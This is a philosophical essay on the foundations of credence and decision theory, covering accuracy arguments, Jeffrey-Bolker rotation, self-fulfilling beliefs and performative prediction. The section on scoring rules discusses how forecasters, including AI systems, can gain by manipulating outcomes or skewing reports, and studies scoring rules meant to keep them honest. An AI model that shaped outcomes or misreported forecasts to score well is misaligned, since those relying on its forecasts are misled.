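The complete class theorem also applies only to agents that already have a utility function. It therefore does not refute *There are no coherence theorems*, which argues that, contrary to a common claim, no theorem shows that agents that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

A post from April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, makes the same complaint and derives the utilities from other assumptions. Its agents choose from lists of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes), and their behaviour depends only on the list. Each agent may also have to choose a successor before it knows which list the successor will face. An agent is reflectively stable if, whenever some candidate would bring about the same results as the agent itself, the agent's choice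 has the same result as picking that candidate. The post proves that an agent is reflectively stable exactly when it maximizes expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties.

The main step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose the agent would choose lottery $a$ from one list even though $a+d$ is available, and lottery $b$ from another list even though $b-d$ is available. A fair coin will decide which list the agent's successor faces.

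- One candidate would choose $a$ and $b$, as the agent would, and another would choose $a$ and $b-d$. On average they bring about $(a+b)/2$ and $(a+b-d)/2$. Stability requires the agent to pick $(a+b)/2$.
- Now replace the second list by one that offers only $b-d$. A candidate who would take $a+d$ from the first list brings about $(a+b)/2$ on average. A candidate who would take $a$, as the agent would, brings about $(a+b-d)/2$. Stability requires the agent to pick $(a+b-d)/2$.

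The agent faces the same two lotteries both times, so it must make the same choice each time. A stable agent therefore never passes up a change in one situation and the opposite change in another. The rest of the proof shows that all its choices lie as far as possible in a single direction, which acts as its utility function.

This improves on the complete class theorem as an argument about utility, but not as an argument about credences, because it takes the probabilities in every lottery as given. The post acknowledges that real agents have to work out the lotteries for themselves. In the separated design, the core works them out, and the theorem gives no reason to think it must follow the rules of probability to do so.

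### Consistent plausibility and accuracy

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published an argument for probability that mentions neither bets nor acts. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition is a real number, and that the plausibility of "not $A$" depends only on the plausibility of $A$. He also assumed that the plausibility of "$A$ and $B$" is some function $F$ of the plausibility of $A$ and the plausibility of $B$ given $A$. There are two ways to work out the plausibility of "$A$ and $B$ and $C$", depending on which pair one combines first, and they should agree. This requires

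$$F(F(x,y),z)=F(x,F(y,z)).$$

If $F$ is smooth enough and increases with each of its inputs, the only solutions are multiplication and rescaled versions of it. We can then rescale the plausibilities so that they obey the rules of probability. For instance, someone who reports the square of her probability satisfies Cox's conditions, and taking square roots recovers her probabilities. The physicist E. T. Jaynes based an account of scientific reasoning on this result. In his account, probability theory extends logic, and decision theory comes later.

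Cox's argument does not depend on choices, but its assumptions are strong. In 1999, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern described a finite set of plausibilities that meets Cox's stated conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Repaired versions of the theorem need a much richer set of propositions. One can also reject the assumption that plausibility is a single number, since someone can decline to rank two obscure hypotheses without contradicting herself.

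Other separatists appeal to accuracy. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that credences that violate the laws of probability are needlessly far from the truth, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed this approach in detail. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of squared differences between the credences and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The woman with a credence of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation has an inaccuracy of $0.49^2+0.51^2=0.5002$, whichever is true. With 0.50 in each, her inaccuracy would be 0.5000, so she would be slightly more accurate in either case.

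The general proof is geometrical, like that of the complete class theorem. The probabilistic credences form a convex set whose corners are the ways the truth could turn out. Moving from any point outside the set to the nearest point inside it brings one closer to every corner. For a point already inside the set, no other point is closer to every corner.

The result depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Suppose exactly one of three people committed a crime, and someone has a credence of 1/3 in the guilt of each. If we add up plain differences instead of squared ones, her inaccuracy is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. If she instead had a credence of zero in the guilt of each, her inaccuracy would be only 1, even though her credences would violate the laws of probability. Defenders of the argument therefore have to explain why squared differences, or measures like them, are the right ones. A popular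 answer is that a good measure should not lead someone with probabilistic credences to expect other credences to be more accurate than her own. Plain differences fail this test, as the example shows.

This approach still relies partly on decision theory because it uses dominance, the principle that rules out (2, 2) when a mix of the other acts is better in both worlds. Pettigrew accepts this and treats accuracy as a kind of utility to which the rules of decision theory apply.

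A separatist might say that the argument only compares credences and that nobody has to choose them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, distinguishes a theory of decision from a theory of valuation, which could help here. His example is a prisoners' dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. He holds that you ought to act nastily, since your choice doesn't affect your twin's, but that it would be better for you if you acted nicely, because your twin would then probably do the same. A separatist could likewise hold that some credences are better than others without having any rule for choosing them. The accuracy argument would then need a norm of evaluation, which is much less than a complete decision theory. But dominance is persuasive only if the facts stay the same whichever credences the agent has, and beliefs that help to make themselves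 true violate that condition.

There is also a close mathematical link between accuracy and betting. Suppose someone with credence $x$ in a statement may buy a one-dollar bet on it at a random price between 0 and 1, and buys whenever the price is below $x$. If the statement is true, she misses a profit of $1-t$ at every price $t$ above $x$. Twice her average missed profit is

$$\int_x^1 2(1-t)\,dt=(1-x)^2,$$

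which is exactly her squared error. If the statement is false, twice her average loss is $x^2$, which is again her squared error. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that a wide class of accuracy measures are averages over simple decisions in this way. A pragmatist can therefore interpret accuracy as usefulness across many possible bets. A separatist can accept the equation and say that credences are useful for so many bets because they are accurate. The mathematics is the same on both views.

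### Reading credences off preferences

*The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Elliott 2024) distinguishes two accounts of what numerical credences represent. On the epistemic account, they represent relations among the agent's beliefs, such as being more confident of one thing than of another. On the decision-theoretic account, they represent how beliefs and desires together produce preferences.

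The epistemic account suits a theory of belief developed separately from decision, but comparisons of confidence may contain too little information to determine credences. Suppose an agent has opinions only about rain and its negation, and is more confident of rain. Credences of 0.51 and 0.99 in rain represent this equally well. Elliott prefers the decision-theoretic account for most Bayesian purposes, because Bayesian theories routinely treat such differences as meaningful.

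Ramsey showed how preferences could supply the missing information. Suppose someone prefers a concert ticket to a book. She can have the ticket if a certain proposition is true and the book if it is false, or the other way round. If she has no preference between these two gambles, her credence in the proposition is 1/2. Ramsey used gambles on such propositions to find the midpoint between two utilities, and so to build a whole scale. Suppose the ticket is worth 10 on this scale and the book 0. If she values "the ticket if it rains, the book otherwise" as highly as a guaranteed prize worth 6, her credence in rain is 0.6.

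This works only if the ticket is worth the same to her in any weather. If the concert is outdoors, a low price for the gamble may reflect a dislike of getting wet rather than doubt that it will rain. Elliott's version of the theory therefore excludes gambles in which the condition changes the value of the prize. Savage made a similar assumption for all outcomes.

If utilities can be state-dependent, meaning that they vary with the state of the world, a person's choices don't determine her credences. The walker under a dark sky has a credence of 0.60 in rain, and utilities of 6 for a walk with the umbrella, 10 for a dry walk without it and 0 for a soaking. Suppose her credence in rain were 0.75 instead, with all her utilities in rain multiplied by 0.8 and all her utilities in dry weather multiplied by 1.6. Taking the umbrella would still have an expected utility of 0.75 × 4.8 + 0.25 × 9.6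 = 6, and leaving it at home would still have 0.25 × 16 = 4. She would make the same choice in every decision of this kind. The only reason to prefer the credence of 0.60 is the assumption that the weather doesn't change how much the outcomes matter to her.

David Matolcsi gives a practical example in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). One might try to measure someone's credence in hyperinflation by offering her bets in dollars, but dollars are worth little during hyperinflation. Suppose her credence is 0.2 and prices would be a hundred times higher. She would then demand $400 if hyperinflation occurs in exchange for paying $1 if it doesn't. If we ignored the change in the value of money, we would infer a credence of about 0.0025.

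Matolcsi suggests betting with a prize that is worth the same whatever the answer to the question, such as a happy planet appearing somewhere far away. This fails for some questions, such as whether we live in a simulation, because it then matters whether the planet appears inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions, but that for the strangest ones we should ask which decision is at stake. If that is right, a core that returns one number for every question will sometimes return a number without a clear meaning.

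### Jeffrey's framework and its rotation

Savage derives credences from preferences among all conceivable gambles, including some that could not exist, such as Broome's example of a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wanted to avoid such impossible gambles, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. In their theory, agents have preferences among propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". Preferring one proposition to another means regarding its truth as better news, so the theory is a form of EDT.

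The utility of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true. Suppose a swim with cramp is worth −5, a swim without cramp is worth 10, and the chance of cramp during a swim is 0.1. The swim is worth 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5. Bolker's axioms allow us to break down every proposition further in this way, so no proposition's utility is independent of the agent's beliefs.

Preferences still contain some information about probability. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are equally good, $C$ is better, and no two of them can be true together. If the agent is indifferent between "$A$ or $C$" and "$B$ or $C$", then $A$ and $B$ must be equally probable, because if $A$ were more probable than $B$, "$A$ or $C$" would have a lower average value than "$B$ or $C$". But Bolker also proved that these preferences do not, in general, determine the agent's credences uniquely.

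To see why, represent each proposition by an arrow with coordinates $(P, Q)$, where $P$ is its probability and $Q$ is its probability times its utility. The utility is then $Q/P$, the slope of the arrow. If two propositions cannot both be true, we get the arrow for "one or the other" by adding their arrows. The agent prefers steeper arrows. If we turn all the arrows through the same angle, their order stays the same, so the agent's preferences do too, as long as every $P$ stays positive. The new coordinates are

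$$P'=P\cos\theta-Q\sin\theta,\qquad Q'=P\sin\theta+Q\cos\theta.$$

This is called Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. Suppose an agent must take a left or a right path and doesn't know whether it is in Left World or Right World. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path leads to bandits worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5. The agent gives each of the four combinations of world and path a credence of 0.25.

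The golden city has the arrow (0.25, 0.25). Rotating it by 30 degrees gives about (0.092, 0.342), which has a slope of 3.73. The four new values of $P$ sum to 0.866, so we divide each by 0.866 to get credences that sum to 1.

| | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
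| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |

Before the rotation, going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right has −0.25. Afterwards the values are 0.97 and 0.29, so going left is still better. But the agent's credence in Left World changes from 0.5 on either path to 0.25 if it goes left and 0.69 if it goes right. The path is now evidence about which world the agent is in, and the higher stakes in Left World compensate for this.

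More evidence would not show which description is correct. Learning something rules out the same possibilities under $P$ and $Q$, and the result is the same whether the rotation comes before or after the update.

The rotation can go only so far, because no probability can be negative. In this example, the golden city's probability falls to zero at 45 degrees. Broome explains that if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, every rotation makes some probability negative, so the preferences do fix the credences. But few people would want the existence of definite credences to depend on whether there are unlimited goods and evils.

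Savage's axioms also exclude the rotation, because it makes the state of the world depend on the agent's act. Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey attribute the difference to Savage's starting with a richer set of preferences, including preferences about causally impossible gambles. Someone who thinks real preferences don't extend that far may regard Savage's unique credences as a product of his assumptions.

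The two descriptions are also equivalent only for an agent that follows EDT. In a variant of the example, the left path is worth 1 in Left World and −1 in Right World, while the right path is worth 0.1 in both. With the original credences, EDT and CDT both favour going right, by 0.1 to 0. After a 30-degree rotation, EDT still favours going right, by 0.72 to 0.58. Despite the new correlation between path and world, CDT uses the overall credence of 0.35 in Left World for both paths, so it now favours going left, by 1.14 to 0.72. An agent that follows CDT would act differently under the two descriptions, so whether preferences fix credences depends partly on which decision theory the agent follows.

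### Probability as a measure of caring

If the same preferences fit different credences, credences might be partly a matter of preference. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, considers this idea in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). On the usual view, only one possible world is real, and probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. A second view is that all possible worlds are real and we are uncertain which one we are in. A third is that some worlds are more real than others. Dai leans towards a fourth view, that all possible worlds are real and an agent's probabilities measure how much it cares about each.

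Dai's reason is that a prior, the agent's credences before it has any evidence, always seems arbitrary. Solomonoff's prior, for example, depends on the choice of universal computer. An arbitrary belief needs to be justified, but people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

A commenter objected that this would permit wishful thinking, because if no fact determines which world is real, people could choose to care only about worlds where everything goes well. Dai answered that people do care about other worlds, and that they don't adopt a prior limited to the good ones for the same reason that they don't change their utility function to make everything infinitely good. Dai also asked whether the commenter would put all his money into lottery tickets if he were persuaded that all worlds are real.

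This reply explains why someone with ordinary concerns would not switch to wishful ones, but it gives no reason to criticize a person who has cared only about lucky worlds all along. On the usual view, such a person is making a mistake, and her credences will probably be inaccurate. But if all the worlds are real, there is no single truth for her credences to be close to, so Joyce's argument from accuracy does not apply. The commenter also recalled that wishing had never worked when he tried it, and took this as evidence that he lives in a world where it doesn't.

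One can also accept the mathematics of the rotation but deny that it supports Dai's view. Jaynes noticed that probabilities and losses enter a decision only as a product, yet he still introduced probabilities first, on other grounds. Traders often set prices using "risk-neutral" probabilities, which combine the chance of an event with the value of money if it happens, and they can do so without mistaking these numbers for forecasts.

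The two notions give different results when an agent's goals change. Suppose the agent on the path comes to like the bandits, so that meeting them is now worth 1 instead of −1. It has learned nothing, so a self-contained core would still return a credence of 0.25 for each of the four cases. But a 30-degree rotation would now give a credence of 0.15 in meeting the bandits, down from 0.39. A designer who can inspect the core therefore has a reason to call the core's numbers the agent's credences.

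This test assumes that we can tell a change of goals from a change of belief. We can do that for a machine built with separate modules for goals and beliefs. But if we know only what an agent prefers, we can describe the same change in its preferences as either a change of goals or a change of belief.

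## Beliefs that help make themselves true

The accuracy argument for probabilistic credences compares each credence with facts that stay the same whatever the agent believes. But an embedded agent's credences are events in its world, and some facts may depend on them. Garrabrant described an example in the comments on *Knowledge is Freedom*, magic that works only for those who believe in it.

Let $f(p)$ be the chance of an event when the agent's credence in it is $p$. A credence is a fixed point if $f(p)=p$, so that it is correct once the agent holds it. Suppose the event is that the agent's next spell works, and that $f(0)=0$ and $f(1)=1$. Then 0 and 1 are both fixed points. A sceptic who is certain that her spells would fail is right, as is a believer who is certain that hers will work, and trying out spells would only confirm what each believes.

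Something other than accuracy therefore has to choose between the two fixed points. Garrabrant thinks it has to be decision theory, but that doesn't quite follow. A core without access to goals could also arrive at a credence of 1, perhaps because it started with a high one. It would arrive there even if every spell burned down a house, though, because it cannot pick a fixed point on the grounds that it is better for the agent.

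Picking the better fixed point differs from the walker's wishful thinking, which led her to leave the skylight open. The believer in magic can safely use her credence in all her other decisions, because it is correct.

### How a proper scoring rule can fail

A scoring rule rewards a forecaster according to the credence she reports and what then happens. It is proper if a forecaster who thinks the chance of an event is $q$ can never expect a better score than by reporting $q$. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. A well-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which uses the squared error from the accuracy arguments. If the forecaster reports $p$, her expected loss is

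$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(q-p)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term on the right measures how far her report is from the chance. The second is the variance, which measures how hard the event is to predict. If she can't affect $q$, she can only reduce the first term, so she does best by reporting $q$.

If the chance depends on her report, she can also reduce the variance. Suppose $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$.

| Credence | Chance | Squared distance | Variance | Expected loss |
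|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The only fixed point is 0.5, which has the highest expected loss of any credence. An agent that minimizes its expected loss will adopt a credence of 0 or 1. If it knows $f$, it knows that this credence is wrong, because the real chance is 0.1 or 0.9.

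### Greaves's Leap and Imps

The philosopher Hilary Greaves examined such cases in "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013). She treated adopting a credence as an act, with accuracy as its utility, and asked which credences the usual decision theories would recommend.

In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is therefore a fixed point. If his credence is $x$, his expected Brier loss is $x(1-x)$, which is 0.25 at a credence of one half and zero at 0 and 1. Under both EDT and CDT, he should be certain of either success or failure. Carr reports in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that Greaves finds this verdict intuitive, because only certainty is sure to match the truth perfectly.

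The Imps case is harder for this approach. Emily can see a child playing in front of her, and ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is $x$, each of the ten has a chance of $1-0.5x$ of coming out to play. If Emily believes what she sees and sets $x=1$, each child's chance is one half. Her best credence for each is then 0.5, which gives a total expected loss of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she sets $x=0$, all ten will certainly come out, and she can be completely right about them. Her total loss is then 1, because she is completely wrong about the child in front of her.

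To maximize total accuracy, Emily should deny what she plainly sees. Philosophers call such an offer an epistemic bribe. This bribe would fail under some other measures of accuracy, but Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that one can construct a successful bribe for any measure. They report that Greaves thinks any plausible theory that makes accuracy the fundamental epistemic good will tell Emily to accept the bribe.

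### Judging beliefs by their consequences

The accuracy arguments seemed to be ordinary decision theory with accuracy as the utility. Carr shows that they in fact use a different kind of expectation. Suppose an agent has a credence of $c$ in an event and is considering a credence of $p$. The arguments give $p$ an expected loss of

$$N_c(p)=c(1-p)^2+(1-c)p^2.$$

This formula keeps the chance of the event at $c$ whatever credence the agent adopts. In Leap, EDT and CDT would replace $c$ with $f(p)$, since adopting $p$ changes the chance. If Bob's credence is 0.5, keeping it scores best under $N_c$, but both decision theories recommend 0 or 1. Carr calls rules based on $N_c$ nonconsequentialist because they leave out the consequences of adopting a belief.

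Carr argues that accuracy theorists therefore have to give something up. If they judge credences by their consequences, they can say that rational belief aims at the truth, but they must abandon conditionalization and even the requirement that credences be probabilities. Suppose a handstand will succeed if and only if the agent's credence in success is at most 0.5. No credence is a fixed point. The most accurate option is a credence of 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. The handstand then succeeds, and the total squared error is 0.25. With credences that sum to 1, the error is at least 0.5. The philosopher Michael Caie accepts that violating the laws of probability can be rational in such cases.

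Carr prefers to keep these laws and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. Her main example is a yoga student whose chance of doing a handstand equals her credence that she will manage it, as in Leap. Carr thinks the student can reasonably have a credence of 0.5. The student might have good evidence that she is the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. The fact that her credence will equal the chance also favours neither success nor failure. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported credences of 1 and 0 but nothing in between.

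These arguments are persuasive for Leap, where every credence is a fixed point, but weaker when few credences are. Carr imagines an event whose chance will differ from the agent's credence by 0.5, unless the credence is 0.79, in which case the chance is also 0.79. She says the evidence does not support a credence of 0.79. But an agent with any other credence would know that it differed from the chance by 0.5, which seems a good epistemic reason not to keep it. Carr also accepts that nonconsequentialist rules need a new justification, because one can no longer defend them by saying that they bring beliefs closer to the truth. If she is right, the accuracy argument for probabilistic credences is incomplete until someone supplies that justification.

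Konek and Levinstein try to keep accuracy as the goal by distinguishing a state of belief from the act of adopting it. They judge an act by its effects and a state by how well it fits the world. Emily's act of accepting the bribe is a good way to become accurate, but once she has accepted it, she knows that a credence of 1 in all eleven children would fit the world better than her own credences do. Konek and Levinstein conclude that her state is irrational, and they hold that epistemic rationality concerns states. Carr reports that James Joyce makes a similar distinction and compares it with the causal decision theorists' view that it can be wise to become a one-boxer but irrational to take one box.

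This explains what is wrong with Emily's belief, but it doesn't settle what Bob should believe. Whatever credence $c$ he has, $N_c$ is lowest at $c$, so he will judge that the credence he has fits the world best. If he has a reason to be confident, it comes from evaluating acts, which a decision system does.

Richard Pettigrew defends taking the bribe. He thinks we usually judge a belief by whether the evidence supports it, which is a good rule of thumb but fails in unusual cases like Emily's. Roth (2026), in *You should believe and desire what would be best*, rejects both Pettigrew's reply and Konek and Levinstein's. Roth imagines a detective who has excellent evidence that her friend Artie is a murderer but does not believe it. "Artie is the murderer, and I don't believe it" is then true and well supported, but it would be false if she believed it. Roth argues that Konek and Levinstein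 have to say that she should believe it, although she should not choose to. Under Pettigrew's rule of thumb, the belief should seem acceptable because the evidence supports it, but it does not seem acceptable.

Roth holds that people should believe what it would be best for them to believe, but that causing other good beliefs does not make a belief better. Emily should therefore refuse the bribe. When a climber will make a jump if and only if he believes he can, Roth's view permits him to believe either that he will succeed or that he will fail. This treatment of both cases is plausible, but it lets the climber hold the belief that will make him fail.

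### Scoring rules for forecasts that affect outcomes

Public forecasts can also influence what they predict. For example, a forecast of a bank run may lead people to withdraw their money. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that strictly proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their forecasts, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study the problem more generally, for human experts and AI systems. They assume that the expert knows $f$ and the person who sets the reward does not. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point of $f$, since such a forecast matches what the expert believes after making it.

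For an event that either happens or doesn't, a short calculation shows why honesty rarely pays. Let $G(p)$ be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is $p$. Under any smooth proper rule, reporting $p$ when the chance is $q$ has an expected score of $G(p)+G'(p)(q-p)$. If we replace $q$ with $f(p)$ and look for the highest score, the best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}.$$

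The error is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or $G'(p)$ is zero. Under the Brier score, the right side is $f'(p)(p-\tfrac12)$. Suppose $f(p)=0.16+0.2p$, which has its fixed point at 0.2. The best report is 0.1, which makes the chance 0.18. When $f$ is a straight line with a slope above one half, as in the example with the table, the best report is always 0 or 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are cases where the only fixed point is not the best report. If $f$ is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly chosen linear functions, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10. These were toy models, so the errors in practice could be larger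 or smaller.

With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. If $G'(p)=e^{Kp}$, then $G'/G''=1/K$, so a large $K$ guarantees a small error. But the penalty for a misreport then varies enormously with the probability. Keeping the error below 0.01 when $f$ has a slope of 0.8 requires $K=80$, and a small misreport then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 600,000 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

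They suggest instead changing what the forecaster optimizes. Suppose she takes the chance $f(p)$ that results from her last forecast as given, chooses the best report for that chance, and repeats the process. Each forecast is then $f$ of the one before. With $f(p)=0.1+0.8p$ and a first forecast of 0.9, the next two forecasts are 0.82 and 0.756, and the sequence approaches 0.5. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point of $f$. This procedure resembles Carr's nonconsequentialist rule, since she ignores the new forecast's effect when choosing it.

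Where there are several fixed points, the starting point can decide which one the process reaches. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the chance of a run is

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated forecasting leads to 0.1 from any first forecast below 0.6, and to 0.9 from any above it. Minimizing the Brier loss directly would be worse, because the best report would be that a run is certain, which makes the chance of one 94.6%. Repeated forecasting produces a more honest report and doesn't steer towards whichever outcome is easiest to predict. But two forecasters with the same evidence and different first guesses may end up with very different chances of a bank run, and neither forecast reflects the fact that a run is bad.

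### Conditional forecasts

Another approach is to forecast the outcome of each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19. Suppose the government will impose social distancing if and only if the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and distancing is sure to prevent them. Then no single forecast can be correct, but the conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome.

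The usual scoring rules can fail even then. Suppose a good result has a chance of 0.5 under one action and 0.25 under another, and the decision maker picks the action with the higher forecast. A forecaster who reports honestly has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. If she instead lowers her forecast for the better action to 0.2, the decision maker picks the worse action, and her expected loss falls to about 0.19. Her lie goes undetected because the decision maker never takes the action she lied about. Boeken and colleagues prove that under broad conditions no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems.

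They offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster with whatever utility the decision maker gets, plus a small bonus for accuracy. For this to work, the decision maker must choose the best action according to the forecast, and the actions must differ in expected utility by more than a known amount. The other is to penalize only the distance between the forecast and the real chances, estimated from several outcomes under the same forecast. The forecaster then gains nothing by making events easier to predict.

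Rewarding forecasts by utility brings goals into their assessment, and a self-contained core excludes goals. The distance penalty doesn't involve goals, but it doesn't distinguish between fixed points either, since the distance is zero at all of them. In the magic example, belief and disbelief would both receive a perfect score.

A defender of the core can still use conditional forecasts. The function $f$ gives the chance for each credence the agent might have, and in these examples $f$ itself doesn't depend on which credence the agent has. A core could therefore work out $f$ without using the agent's goals and report all the fixed points, and the decision system would then pick one. This keeps the evidence free of wishful thinking, but the core is no longer self-contained, because a choice determines one of its credences.

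### Slepnev's fairness objection

Vladimir Slepnev, who commented on Garrabrant's post as cousin_it, replied that the magic example is outside the scope of decision theory. He thinks decision theory is for what he and others used to call "fair" situations, where an agent's outcome depends only on its decisions. If the outcome can also depend on the agent's inner state, then an agent can be penalized for using any given decision theory, so no theory can be optimal. Garrabrant did not answer this directly and listed his other arguments instead.

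Slepnev is right that a theory should not have to succeed in a world designed to punish whoever uses it, since an agent could avoid the punishment only by abandoning the theory. But the chasm in Leap does not react to how Bob forms his beliefs. Anyone with the same credence has the same chance of making the jump, whether the credence came from careful reasoning, a coach or a pill. If we count adopting a credence as one of Bob's options, his chance depends on which option he picks, and the problem is fair in Slepnev's sense. Bob's decision system must then be able to influence his credences, as Garrabrant claims it should.

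The objection doesn't apply to public forecasts, because a newspaper's readers react to what it prints, and printing something is an ordinary act. In many cases between forecasts and magic, other people notice what someone believes. Carr mentions an actor from a television comedy who auditions for the part of a frightened prison inmate. He is more likely to get it if he expects to fail, because his fear will then be real. An embedded agent can't assume that its own beliefs will never have effects like this.

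In many ordinary cases, however, the decision system has little role in determining the belief. If the slope of $f$ always stays between −1 and 1 by some margin, there is exactly one fixed point, and a core can find it by repeated forecasting without information about the agent's goals. A jumper whose confidence helps only slightly can form an accurate credence and then decide whether to jump.

When confidence helps a lot, the decision system may have reason to reject even a unique fixed point. Suppose a jumper's chance of success is $0.1+0.8p$, where $p$ is her credence that she will succeed. Reaching the other side is worth 10 to her, falling is worth −40, and turning back is worth 0. At the fixed point of 0.5, where her credence equals her chance, jumping has an expected utility of −15, so she turns back. If she makes herself certain of success, her chance rises to 0.9 and jumping has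 an expected utility of 5, so she does better with a credence that is 0.1 too high. But if falling were worth −200, jumping would have an expected utility of −11 even if she were certain of success. She would jump anyway, because her certainty would lead her to expect 10. She therefore has to decide whether to jump before she makes herself confident, using an accurate estimate of how confidence will affect her chance.

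## Beliefs about one's own choice

The jumper's future also depends on whether she jumps, and so far she has needed no credence about that. An agent that models only its surroundings can leave out its own acts, as AIXI does by treating them as inputs. A core that models the whole world can't easily leave them out, because the agent's next act is an event in that world and is connected with other events.

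Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq while believing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If his credence that she will worry is 0.3, his credence that he will go to Iraq must be 0.3 too. So a core that doesn't assign a credence to his going to Iraq can't assign one to her worrying either.

The same happens in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks the prediction is 99% likely to be right whichever way it chooses. If its credence that it will take one box is $q$, its credence that the opaque box holds the million is

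$$0.99q+0.01(1-q)=0.01+0.98q.$$

An agent with a credence of 0.5 that the million is there must therefore have a credence of 0.5 that it will take one box, whether or not anyone meant the core to predict this.

### Whether deliberation excludes prediction

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent can't have credences about which option it will choose while it is deliberating. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. People who hold this view usually accept that the agent can have credences about its future choices, and that onlookers can have credences about its present one.

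Some of their arguments concern bets. Suppose a diner values white wine at $8 and red wine at $5, and someone offers her a bet that she will order red. She will take the bet and order red if her net gain from winning is more than $3. She would therefore pay $1 for a bet that returns $5, or $96 for one that returns $100, since she gains $4 either way. Normally, buying the $1 bet would suggest a credence of at least 0.2 that she will order red, and buying the $96 bet a credence of at least 0.96. Here her choices depend only on the gain, and Spohn concludes that she has no such credence.

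In Levi's version, the agent names her own credence $p$ that she will order red. She receives $1-(1-p)^2$ dollars if she orders red and $1-p^2$ dollars if she orders white, so she can get the full dollar by reporting certainty about whichever wine she then orders. Since she prefers white, she will report 0 and order white, so this method can only reveal certainty.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Hájek reply that offering the diner a bet changes what she will do, so the bet can't measure what she believed before the offer. Herrmann (2023) agrees in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's argument would also rule out credences about future choices. A large enough bet that the diner will order a certain wine next Tuesday would give her a reason to order it, yet surely she can have a credence now about what she will order. These replies succeed unless one defines credences as dispositions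 to bet.

Spohn also argues that credences about acts play no part in a decision, because an agent compares how good its options are, not how likely it is to take them. This holds for Savage's theory but not for every theory. Suppose a perfect predictor has put $100 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave behind. If the agent's credence that it will take the left box is $q$, then under CDT the left box is worth $100(1-q)$ dollars and the right box $100q$. An agent that is 80% sure of taking the left box should prefer the right box, and only a credence of one half leaves it with no reason to change its mind.

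Levi's strongest argument starts from the premise that rules of choice should be able to exclude some of an agent's options. Suppose the agent knows its own preferences and is certain that it will choose the best option. Its credence that it will choose any other option is then zero. If the agent can't regard an act as an option when it is certain it won't perform it, only the best option remains, and the rule "choose the best" has nothing to exclude.

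Hájek answers that someone who is certain to choose red is still able to choose white. James Joyce answers that the agent controls the evidence about its own decision, since it can change its mind. Herrmann objects that both replies give the agent an ability it is certain it will never use. He prefers an answer from Jeffrey, who pointed out in 1977 that an agent may be unsure of its act because its preferences may change before it acts. The agent has positive credence in several options while it might still learn something that would change its ranking, and credence 1 in the best option once it has nothing left to learn. Herrmann accepts Levi's conclusion that no real decision remains at that point.

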